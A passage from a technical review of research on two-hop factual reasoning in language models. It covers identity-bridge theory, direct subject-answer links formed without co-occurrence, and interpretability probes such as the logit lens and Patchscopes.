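The successes in these experiments are easier to apply to large models than the failures. If an eight-layer transformer can correctly answer new two-hop questions when the subject and answer hardly ever appeared together, transformers don't need such co-occurrence to compose facts. SOCRATES and the exact search of OLMo 7B's training text led to the same conclusion with real facts. A much larger model may still learn to rely on shortcuts.

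The failures are harder to interpret because each experiment lacked something that natural text might provide. Balesni and colleagues used 450 two-hop facts and 1,386 single-hop facts, a ratio of about one to three, and they mention this low ratio as a possible reason for the failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used a ratio of nearly seven to one because Wang and colleagues had found that the ratio strongly affects whether a model generalizes. Nobody knows the ratio in ordinary pretraining text, though it is surely far below seven to one for most entities.

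GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeed on questions with country bridges, which would be hard to explain if models needed such a high ratio everywhere. Varied practice may partly make up for a low ratio. Statements about a country's capital, president or currency all require the model to get from an unnamed country to a fact about it, and the model may be able to reuse some of what it learns from them to find the anthem. The artificial facts in most of these experiments are random, so practice with one doesn't help the model find another. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether related facts that occur together in long natural documents could replace explicit two-hop statements.

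Size alone doesn't remove the problem. When both facts were invented and learned separately, GPT-4o did no better than Llama 3 8B, although it is much more capable and had been trained on many two-step statements about the real world. But GPT-4o learned the invented facts through finetuning, and no comparable experiment has put thousands of invented facts in the pretraining text of a model that large. It is still unclear how much of its failure came from learning the facts separately and how much from learning them after pretraining.

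## How a direct link can form without co-occurrence

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025, revised 2026), Lin, Chen and Xu trained small models only on single-hop facts, and the models formed direct links between subjects and answers that had never appeared together in a training example. This result challenges the assumption behind corpus filters that a model can link a subject directly to an answer only if it has seen the two together.

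### The identity bridge

In the simplest version of the experiment, there are N subjects, N bridge entities and N answers, matched one to one. Each training example is a short sequence of symbols:

- First hop: (subject, r1) → bridge
- Second hop: (bridge, r2) → answer
- Identity bridge: (bridge) → bridge

The test is the two-hop question (subject, r1, r2) → answer, which never appears in training for any subject. Models could pass this test when their training included the third kind of example, which teaches only that an entity such as Cambodia is itself, but failed without it.

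Lin and colleagues observed this in small transformers of the GPT-2 type and in a much simpler model, which adds up the vectors for the symbols in the question and converts the sum into a score for each possible output. The score is therefore a sum of separate contributions:

score(output) = W(subject, output) + W(r1, output) + W(r2, output)

W is a table with a row for every input symbol and a column for every possible output. This model can't compose in the usual sense, because it has no second step for looking up a fact about the bridge entity. If it answers correctly for every subject, part of the preference for the right answer must come from the subject's own row.

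### How an empty cell gets a value

No training example pairs a subject with its answer as the correct output, so a table can fit the training data without storing anything useful in the cell for that pair. The cell can still end up useful because of which table gradient training arrives at, out of the many that fit the data equally well.

The model does not store W as a single table. It stores two smaller objects, the symbol vectors E and the output projection P, and W is their product. Once the model gets every training example right, further training mostly increases its margins (the leads of correct outputs over wrong ones), and it tends towards the solution with the largest margins for a given total size of E and P. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, worked out the consequence for a closely related model with one attention layer. Keeping two factors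 small amounts to keeping the nuclear norm of their product small:

‖W‖\* = minimum of ½(‖E‖² + ‖P‖²) over all E and P with EP = W

Here ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up its rows. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one pattern has only one nonzero singular value. Keeping the nuclear norm low therefore favors low-rank matrices, whose rows are built from a few shared patterns.

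A small example shows the effect for three entities, the law university, Cambodia and the Cambodian anthem. The numbers come from a table that Lin and colleagues construct in their proof, not from measurements of a trained model, and they leave out constants that do not affect any comparison.

| Input symbol | Cambodia | Other countries | Cambodian anthem | Other anthems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The university | 1 | 0 | **0.5** | 0 |
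| Cambodia | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r1 ("is in the country") | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| r2 ("has the anthem") | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the rows gives the right output for all three training examples, by a margin of at least 1. With the university and r1 as input, Cambodia scores 1.5 and every other output scores 0.5 or less. With Cambodia alone as input, Cambodia scores 2 and its anthem scores 1. With Cambodia and r2 as input, the anthem scores 2, and Cambodia and the other anthems each score 1.

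For the two-hop question, the model adds the rows for the university, r1 and r2. The Cambodian anthem gets 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1 point, while Cambodia and the other anthems get 0.5 each. The correct answer wins only because of the 0.5 in bold. If that cell were zero, Cambodia, its anthem and all the other anthems would tie at 0.5, but the model would still answer the training examples just as correctly.

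The nuclear norm explains why training prefers 0.5. Consider the four cells that link the university and Cambodia to Cambodia and its anthem. For a block of two rows and two columns, the nuclear norm is √(sum of squares + 2|determinant|):

| University's score for the anthem | Nuclear norm of the block | Square root of the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √(6 + 2) = 2.83 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | √(6.25 + 0) = 2.50 | 2.50 |
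| 1 | √(7 + 2) = 3.00 | 2.65 |

Filling the empty cell with 0.5 makes the university's scores (1 and 0.5) half of Cambodia's (2 and 1), so both rows follow the same pattern. The university resembles Cambodia in the first column because both have to produce "Cambodia", and in the simplest table that resemblance extends to the second column.

The last column of this table is the Frobenius norm, which depends only on the size of the entries and is lowest when the empty cell stays at zero. This norm is the relevant one for a model that stores W as a single table, so such a model should not form the link. Huang and colleagues confirmed the difference on their own task. Their two models could express the same tables and both fit the training data perfectly, but only the model with two separate factors got the untrained cases right.

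### The two theorems

Lin and colleagues turn this argument into a minimization problem:

minimize ½‖W‖\*² subject to score(correct output) − score(any other output) ≥ 1 for every training example

Theorem 1 says that if training includes the identity bridge, the solution has a positive margin on every held-out two-hop question:

score(answer) − score(any other output) > 0

Without the identity bridge, the margin is negative for every such question (Theorem 2). The proof shows that the bridge entity then outscores the answer, so the model would output "Cambodia" when asked for the anthem. Language models also make this kind of mistake, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

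Without the identity examples, the only requirements on the same four cells are a score of 1 for Cambodia in the university's row and a score of 1 for the anthem in Cambodia's row. With zeros in the other two cells, the nuclear norm is 2, the lowest possible value. Putting 0.5 in the cell for the university and the anthem would raise it to 2.06, so minimizing the norm no longer favors filling that cell. The identity examples add a high score for "Cambodia" to Cambodia's row, alongside its score for the anthem, and the university's row can share that pattern.

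The theorems cover only the additive model, which gives every symbol in the question equal weight, and data with one relation per hop. Theorem 1 also needs a sufficiently large N, and the analysis adopts a technical condition from Huang and colleagues that excludes solutions of a less regular form. More importantly, the theorems describe the exact solution of the minimization problem. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that gradient training may not reach it, and rely on experiments in which the model's learned scores closely resembled the predicted ones. The theorems therefore show that a direct link can form this way, but not how often one forms in large models.

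### Links through a shared bridge

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, independently reached a similar result using a small model whose attention weights are also trained. They treat two-hop reasoning as a case of analogy. If two entities share one property, training gives them similar internal representations, and another property learned for one then carries over to the other. The identity bridge gives Cambodia the property "Cambodia", which the university also has, so the anthem learned for Cambodia carries over to the university.

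They also found that the transfer works if the model learns the shared property before the additional one. In the reverse order, the model can fit all the training examples and still transfer nothing. This suggests that the university's link to the anthem would form more easily if the model already represented the university as Cambodian when it learned the anthem.

This makes it harder to use edits to detect shortcuts, because a direct link doesn't necessarily preserve the old answer. If the link exists only because the subject and the bridge have similar representations, new information about the bridge may also change what the model associates with the subject. The model could then give the updated answer without going through the bridge. This is a conjecture, because the theory covers newly learned properties rather than edits to old ones.

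The shared property can also link a subject to an answer that appeared only with other subjects. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. Each person had a first fact, such as a country of residence, and 20% also had a second, such as a programming language. Everyone in that 20% who lived in the same country used the same language. The researchers then asked the models which languages the other 80% used, though those people's names had never appeared with any language in training.

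The models tended to give these people the programming language of their compatriots, although living in a country doesn't imply using a particular one. Huang and colleagues measured the average position of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top. A model that ranked the programming languages above the other candidates, but in random order, would average 2. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.77 for country and programming language and 0.93 for profession and favorite color. Across the five models and four arbitrary pairings, 17 of the 20 averages were below 2, some only slightly. One exception was Qwen-2-7B, which averaged 4.55 when cities were paired with the wrong languages, which conflicted with what it had already learned.

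A corpus filter doesn't exclude this kind of link. It checks for documents that mention both the law university and the anthem, but a model could also learn the association from documents that mention the anthem along with other Cambodian universities.

### Subjects with several possible answers

So far, each subject has had only one possible answer, which is the easiest case for a direct link. Lin and colleagues made it harder by giving each subject C first relations, each leading to a different bridge entity, so that the subject alone no longer determines the answer. For example, a person's countries of birth, citizenship and death might have up to three different anthems.

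As C rose from 1 to 9, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell, and the GPT-2 models declined much as the additive model did. We would expect this if both relied on direct links. In the additive model, the subject's row can raise the scores of all of that person's possible anthems, but "country of death" adds the same amount to a given anthem's score whoever the person is. A model that could only narrow the answer down to the subject's C possibilities and then guess would be right 50% of the time at C = 2 and 11% at C = 9.

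Starting the GPT-2 models with very small parameter values (small initialization) and shrinking the parameters slightly at every training step (weight decay) recovered much of the lost accuracy. Both changes push training further toward simple solutions. They also made the internal state after the subject and first relation more similar to the state for the bridge entity. In a model with C = 2, the direct link from subject to answer appeared first, while two-hop accuracy was still poor. Accuracy then rose as the two states became more alike.

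The later stage may no longer count as a shortcut, because the model now uses the first relation to reach a state that resembles the right bridge entity, then applies what it has learned about that entity. Lin and colleagues say that a model needs information about the bridge in these harder cases, and this comes close to composition. Their results are therefore better evidence of a direct link at C = 1 than of direct links in two-hop answers generally.

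The additive model failed on three-hop questions after training on only single-hop facts and identity bridges, but succeeded when the training data also included two-hop facts.

An independent test found that the effect disappears in a denser set of facts. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an eight-layer GPT-2-type model on 200 entities with 20 relations each. Identity bridges without two-hop examples produced no two-hop generalization. The reason may be that each subject has up to 400 two-hop questions but only 200 possible answers, so an average entity is the right answer to about two of them, and a general preference for particular answers barely helps. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial values might have helped, as they did for Lin and colleagues. Venuto and Venuto say that the settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

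Venuto and Venuto got their model to answer new questions in another way. The training text included two-hop examples built from 95% of the facts, and it repeated every single fact with a placeholder in front, which put the fact in the second-hop position. The model eventually answered two-hop questions about the remaining 5% of facts perfectly. This worked only if the facts used in two-hop examples also appeared in the placeholder format, and it failed completely without any two-hop examples. Venuto and Venuto conclude that the model applied a rule for combining facts to new material instead of forming new shortcuts. The density of the data supports this conclusion, since direct links from the subject could hardly have produced perfect accuracy.

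Similar representations can also help a model that works in two steps. *DiscoLoop* (2026) studied a looped transformer in which the second pass through the layers performs the second hop. The bridge entity could be decoded after the first pass, but its internal vector did not fully match the vector that represents the same entity as an input. Making the two vectors more alike improved two-hop generalization, possibly because it made a fact easier to look up. Since the same similarity creates a shortcut in a model that answers in one step, finding it in a large model would not show which route the model takes.

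### Leaving out the first relation

Lin and colleagues also looked for direct links in pretrained language models. They used TwoHopFact, a set of questions about real entities that Sohee Yang, Elena Gribovskaya and colleagues published in 2024. They selected the test questions by bridge entity so that they would differ from the training material. They fine-tuned several models on single-hop facts and then gave them prompts that left out the first relation. For example, a question about the birthplace of a novel's author became, in effect, "[the novel] was born in the city of".

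Lin and colleagues sorted the questions into those a model answered correctly both before and after fine-tuning, those it answered correctly only afterwards, and those it still got wrong. When a model answered the full question correctly, the shortened prompt also tended to make the right city more likely. For questions the model still got wrong, that probability rose only slightly. Tests with MuSiQue, another set of multi-hop questions, gave similar results. They conclude that success on two-hop questions depends on a stronger association between subject and answer.

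The pattern fits Lin and colleagues' theory, but it has at least three other possible explanations. First, the novels and cities are real, so a model may have been trained on many documents that mention both a novel and its author's birthplace. Fine-tuning on related facts may then have made that association easier to retrieve. Lin and colleagues don't report a corpus search that would rule this out, so their probe can't show that the links formed without co-occurrence.

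Second, the model may interpret the faulty prompt as referring to the author and then retrieve the author's birthplace, which would be composition. The SOCRATES researchers avoided Biran and colleagues' shortened prompt about the spouse of "Imagine" for the same reason.

Third, the way the questions are grouped favors the result. The second group contains only questions for which fine-tuning moved the model towards the right answer. The shortened prompt has the same subject and second relation as the full one, so nearly any change that makes the city more likely after the full prompt would also make it more likely after the shortened one. The comparison would therefore give much the same result for a model that composes.

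Adding identity bridges to the fine-tuning data did not significantly improve these models' accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned them from pretraining. As evidence, they report that versions of OLMo saved during pretraining could repeat bridge entities with high accuracy. But a model can repeat a name by copying it from the prompt, without the kind of stored association that the theory describes.

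Balesni and colleagues' invented people would allow a cleaner test, because earlier co-occurrence could not explain a positive result. For example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. A researcher could ask for "the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen" and see whether the creator of Scala becomes more likely than the creators of other languages. The model might still treat the question as one about her favorite language, but that reinterpretation is less natural than going from a novel to its author. The researcher could also suppress the model's internal representation of Scala, because a direct link should still produce the effect.

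### What this means for filtered questions

If a model correctly answers a question whose subject and answer never appeared together in pretraining, then co-occurrence is not necessary for a correct answer, but this doesn't prove that the model composed the answer in steps.

The additive model shows how indirect links could produce correct answers to the country questions in SOCRATES. For example, a Cambodian university's name favors everything Cambodian, the request for an anthem favors all anthems, and the Cambodian anthem is the only output that both favor. The university is in only one country, so the first relation hardly matters. A person is connected with several years, such as those of birth, death and major successes, so a year question is more like the cases with a higher C, where direct links help less.

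The order in which OLMo 7B learned its facts does not rule out indirect links either, because a direct link built from the two single-hop facts would also form only after the model had learned both.

A better test would use two questions about the same subject that differ only in the first relation. A researcher could choose a little-known painter who was born in one country and died in another, check that no document mentions the painter with either country's anthem, and then ask separately for the anthem of the painter's country of birth and of the country where the painter died. A direct link from the painter's name would favor both anthems in both questions, so a model that relied on it should often confuse the two. A model that reliably gave the right anthem would have to be using the first relation to select the country.

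## Signs inside the model of a direct or a composed answer

Corpus counts can show that a model could have learned a direct link, but not whether it used that link to answer a particular question. Measurements inside the model might show this. Some researchers decode a model's internal states into words and look for the bridge entity. Others intervene by changing a state while the model processes a question, then check whether the answer changes. Neither method reveals much about co-occurrence unless the researchers also know which subjects and answers appeared together in training. Of the studies of two-hop pathways below, only the one on SOCRATES filtered its questions with a corpus search.

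### Bridge recall on TwoHopFact

Yang and colleagues used well-known entities in Wikidata to build TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To find out whether a model recalls Stevie Wonder, they took its internal state at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then applied the step that normally turns the final layer's state into next-token probabilities, a technique known as the logit lens. The recall score is the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name:

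recall at a layer = log P(first token of "Stevie Wonder" | state at that layer)

They compared this score with the score for the same prompt about another song, "Thriller". If the model recalled nothing, the original prompt should score higher half the time. At the best layer, it scored higher 71% of the time in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model.

The title "Superstition" might raise the score for Stevie Wonder whatever words surround it, so this comparison doesn't show that the model used the phrase "the singer of". To test this, the researchers also kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The original prompt produced the higher score in 63% of these comparisons for the 7B model and 76% for the 70B model.

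A model could recall Stevie Wonder without using him to find the answer. To test for use, Yang and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities after the two-hop prompt (p₂) with those after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" (p₁):

consistency = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which tends to be low when two distributions agree. At the best layer, moving the internal state very slightly in the direction that most increases recall was calculated to raise consistency for 64% of prompts in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B and 61% in the 70B, where chance would give 50%. So although the larger models recalled the bridge more often, they were no better at using it.

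Both tests succeeded together for 46% of prompts in the 7B model, which the researchers compare with a chance level of 25%. But this joint figure adds little to the separate success rates of 71% and 64%, which would give 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% if the tests were independent. This estimate is rough because the peaks come from different layers.

The evidence is stronger for some types of prompt. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types had a joint success rate above 64%. The abstract gives this as more than 80% of prompts, but the threshold was 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. One type that exceeded this threshold in all three models asks for the national anthem of a country described by its president, which fits the good results for country bridges on SOCRATES.

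Yang and colleagues do not describe a control for subject-answer co-occurrence, and their well-known subjects probably appear in many documents with the answers. They also say that the pathway they measured may not be the main one that determines the output. Their study is therefore evidence that a route through the bridge entity exists, but a direct link from subject to answer could still have produced many of the answers.

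### Reading internal states with Patchscopes

The logit lens gives a score for one token at a time. Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues developed, gets the model to describe an internal state in ordinary text. For the prompt about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the two-hop prompt and save its internal state at one token and one layer, for example at the end of "the performer of Imagine".
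2. Give the model a second prompt that contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by the placeholder "x".
3. Replace the internal state for "x" at some layer with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue writing. If it names John Lennon, the saved state contained information about him.

Biran and colleagues found that this method can detect a bridge entity in early layers where the logit lens doesn't yet rank it among the top tokens. It also has many chances to succeed, because they inserted the state from every layer into every layer and sampled three continuations each time. For a model with 32 layers, that makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 continuations per token examined.

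*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, using SOCRATES questions for which the model could recall both facts. The bridge entity appeared more often when it was a country than when it was a year, so scores on year questions may be low because the model often doesn't work out the year.

The corpus filter makes this result unusually relevant, but Patchscopes may reveal countries more readily than birth years. The second prompt describes DiCaprio as American and Samsung as South Korean. If the SOCRATES researchers used the same prompt as Biran and colleagues, whose method they followed, a state that represents a Cambodian university could easily lead the model to write "a university in Cambodia", even if the model had not worked out the country to answer the question. A short description of an actress is less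 likely to give her year of birth. Running Patchscopes on sentences that mention the university without asking about its country would show how large this effect is.

SOCRATES leaves out questions whose subject and answer co-occur, so the result can't show whether the bridge would be harder or easier to find in those questions.

### Bridges that come too late

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to compare correct two-hop answers with wrong ones in cases where the model answered each hop correctly on its own. The table shows how often they found the bridge entity at the end of the phrase that describes it, and the average layer where they first found it.

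| Model | Bridge found, correct answers | Bridge found, failures | First layer, correct answers | First layer, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

They conclude that models often fail because they identify the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second hop. The averages support this for the two LLaMA 3 models and Pythia 12B. The difference is tiny in LLaMA 2 7B, and in the other two models the bridge appears slightly earlier in failures.

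An intervention called back-patching tests the explanation more directly. The researchers saved a state from a later layer, copied it into an earlier layer at the same token, and reran the computation from there. This gives the model another pass through layers that may hold the missing fact. For 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token, the model then answered correctly with at least one pair of layers.

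This is better evidence of unfinished composition than a readable bridge in a correct answer, since any direct link the model had was too weak to produce the right answer. But a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs of layers to try, and a single success among them counts. Extra processing might also strengthen a weak direct link. Inserting states from unrelated prompts would show how often at least one of so many attempts succeeds by chance.

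Biran and colleagues used shortened prompts rather than corpus counts to exclude shortcuts. Many of the remaining subject-answer pairs may therefore co-occur in the pretraining text. The researchers observed the bridge entity in early layers and the answer in later ones, as expected if the model composes the two facts. This order doesn't rule out a direct link that also contributes to the answer.

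Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied wrong answers that give the bridge entity instead of the final answer. Their example is the prompt "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", which should be completed with Leopold. They compared how Llama 2 7B ranked three candidates on 568 such questions about people. The correct person ranked first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (Mozart's mother, Maria, in the example) in 42.4%, and the subject's own spouse (Constanze) in 5.3%.

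They attribute the errors to word order. The model processes "mother" before "spouse", so its state at "mother" is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", and the upper layers already favor Maria. In the failures, the model draws on this state at around layer 28, and the few remaining layers raise Maria's score more than Leopold's.

This fits the idea that the second hop starts too late, and it suggests that models often complete the first hop even when they answer incorrectly. The correct answers are harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues used the same kind of shortcut filter as Biran and colleagues and did not count co-occurrences. Leopold Mozart, for example, appears with his son in many documents, so a model could name him without identifying Maria.

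### Answers that become readable before the bridge

If a model composes facts layer by layer, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found many cases where the order was reversed. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions with two, three and four hops, using only questions for which the model answered every single-hop question and the full question correctly. These are their results for Llama 3 8B:

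| Hops | Average first layer, first bridge (at the subject) | Average first layer, answer (at the last token) | Questions where the answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

The last column covers only questions where both entities became readable (258, 185 and 116 questions). For two-hop questions, the answer became readable first in more than a third of individual cases, although the average shows no inversion, as Liu and colleagues report. In GPT-J, the first bridge became readable well before the answer on average even for four-hop questions (5.37 against 9.47).

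One reading is that the early answer comes from a direct shortcut, since an answer that the model has already found at layer 4 can't depend on a bridge that it first identifies at layer 6. Liu and colleagues allow for such a route. They describe the answer's probability as a sum over several possible paths:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop-by-hop path) × P(answer | hop-by-hop path) + P(direct path) × P(answer | direct path) + other paths

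They did not control for subject-answer co-occurrence. Ju and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the MQuAKE pairs they checked had appeared together in public text, so direct links from subject to answer are quite plausible here.

The other reading is that the model composes the facts, but entities become readable in a different order from the one in which it uses them. A state might contain enough about Cambodia to select its anthem before Patchscopes can extract the name "Cambodia". The information may therefore have arrived earlier than the first layer where a tool finds the entity. Liu and colleagues propose that context from later words in a question lets a model recall facts about later hops before the earlier bridges are readable.

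Some of the early answers may also be noise. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes can produce frequent names, such as countries and cities, from early states that contain little information. An answer that is a common country could therefore seem to appear very early. When they kept only the descriptions most similar to the question, the four-hop average for Llama 3 remained inverted, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the filter.

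They also tested whether the early states affect the answer. They ran the model normally, replaced the state at one token and layer with the state from a run with noise added to the subject, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens had a larger effect than replacing the subject's states. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. Llama 3 8B, which showed the clearer inversion on four-hop questions, therefore seems to depend less on its early states at the end of the question. This makes it risky to infer a direct shortcut from the fact that the answer can be read from early layers.

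### Direct and composed processing side by side

A model can use different routes for different questions, or more than one route for the same question. Khandelwal and Pavlick found evidence that Llama 3 3B uses different routes for different questions. For each question the model answered correctly, they used the logit lens to rank the intermediate answer among all tokens at every layer. The question's score was 1 divided by the best rank, so first place gives 1 and tenth place gives 0.1. Across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers, 82% of the questions scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so most had either almost no trace of the intermediate answer or a clear one.

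The type of task explained much of the difference. The intermediate answer tended to be missing in tasks where a single fixed shift could move the model's input vector for a subject close to its output vector for the answer (r² = 0.65). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models treat such tasks as basic relations and compute them directly.

They did not count co-occurrences, but their result is related to Merullo and colleagues' finding that relations whose subjects and objects often appear together are more likely to have a good linear map. Frequent co-occurrence might make a two-hop relation easy to represent as a single step, and the model might then skip the bridge. None of these studies tested the whole path from co-occurrence to skipping the bridge, and 12 tasks that include arithmetic and translation are weak evidence for it. The correlation between geometry and missing intermediate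 answers also fell to r² = 0.30 with another decoding method, a version of Patchscopes.

The Dallas example from Lindsey and colleagues is still the most instructive case of two routes within one question. Replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California made it answer Sacramento, so the route through the state was strong enough to overcome any direct support that "Dallas" gave to Austin. This doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the inserted California signal may have been stronger than the original Texas signal, in which case it could override even a substantial direct link. The example also doesn't control for how often Dallas and Austin appear together in pretraining text.

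### A readable bridge and a used one

Decoding can be misleading because a model may not use the information that is readable inside it. In 33% to 65% of the failures that Biran and colleagues studied, depending on the model, Patchscopes decoded the correct answer at the last token, but the model gave a different one. If a model can fail to use a readable answer at the position where it has to respond, it can also fail to use a readable bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick likewise found clear traces of intermediate answers on questions that the model got wrong.

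The logit lens can also miss an intermediate answer that the model does represent, because it only detects information in the form the model uses to produce words. For example, the lens did not find the director in Khandelwal and Pavlick's film questions, but the model could have represented the director in some other form.

An intervention can test whether the model uses an intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick took the state in which an intermediate answer was most visible and inserted it into a related task with a different input. For example, they moved a state from a question about one word's antonym in German into a question about another word's antonym in Spanish. If the state carries the first word's English antonym and the model uses it, the model should now favor the Spanish translation of that antonym.

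In questions with a visible intermediate answer, the measure for the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, and the measure for the predicted new answer rose by 0.20. The measure for the German translation also rose, by 0.24, so the inserted state contained more than the English antonym. Effects were smaller when the intermediate answer was a company and the question asked for its headquarters or chief executive, and smaller still when there was no visible intermediate answer. The evidence that models use a readable intermediate answer is therefore weaker for these factual questions than for translation.

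Interventions can also mislead when a direct link and a composed route support the same answer. Removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Replacing the bridge avoids this problem because the two routes then support different answers.

### Comparing routes at high and zero counts

To find out what co-occurrence does inside a model, researchers would need to measure both routes on questions with high subject-answer counts and on questions with counts of zero. None of the studies above makes this comparison. Ju and colleagues came closest when they compared neuron overlap at high and low counts, but overlap can't distinguish the two routes.

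After matching the groups for relations, fame and knowledge of the individual facts, the researchers could replace the bridge, as in the Dallas example, and calculate two numbers:

- bridge strength = the rise in the score for Sacramento when California replaces Texas
- direct strength = the score for Austin when the subject is Dallas and the bridge is California, minus the score for Austin when the subject is a city outside Texas and the bridge is also California

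The second number estimates how much "Dallas" still pushes the model toward Austin after the model's normal bridge, Texas, is replaced. Some information about Texas will probably survive the replacement and inflate the estimate, but the inflation should be about equal in well-matched groups.

If co-occurrence creates direct links, direct strength should be higher in the high-count group. If high counts mainly reflect fame and better knowledge of the facts, the difference should largely disappear after matching. If direct strength is clearly above zero in the other group, and a better replacement of the bridge does not remove it, that would suggest some links formed without co-occurrence, like those in Lin and colleagues' small models.

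Suitable questions already exist in Compositional Celebrities. In the audit of that set against Dolma, the subject and answer appeared together for 301 of the questions asking for the Estonian name of a celebrity's country of birth, and did not for 167. For questions asking for the winner of the literature prize in a celebrity's year of birth, the numbers were 620 and 88. The researchers would still have to search for aliases and match the subjects by fame, which would leave fewer questions.

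OLMo is the obvious model to test because its training text is public. The 7B version may know too few Estonian country names and compose facts too rarely to give a clear result, so a larger open model would be better, with co-occurrences counted again in its own training text. Models have the most trouble composing facts when the bridge is a year, and would gain most from a shortcut there. Including both categories would also show whether co-occurrence matters more in that case.
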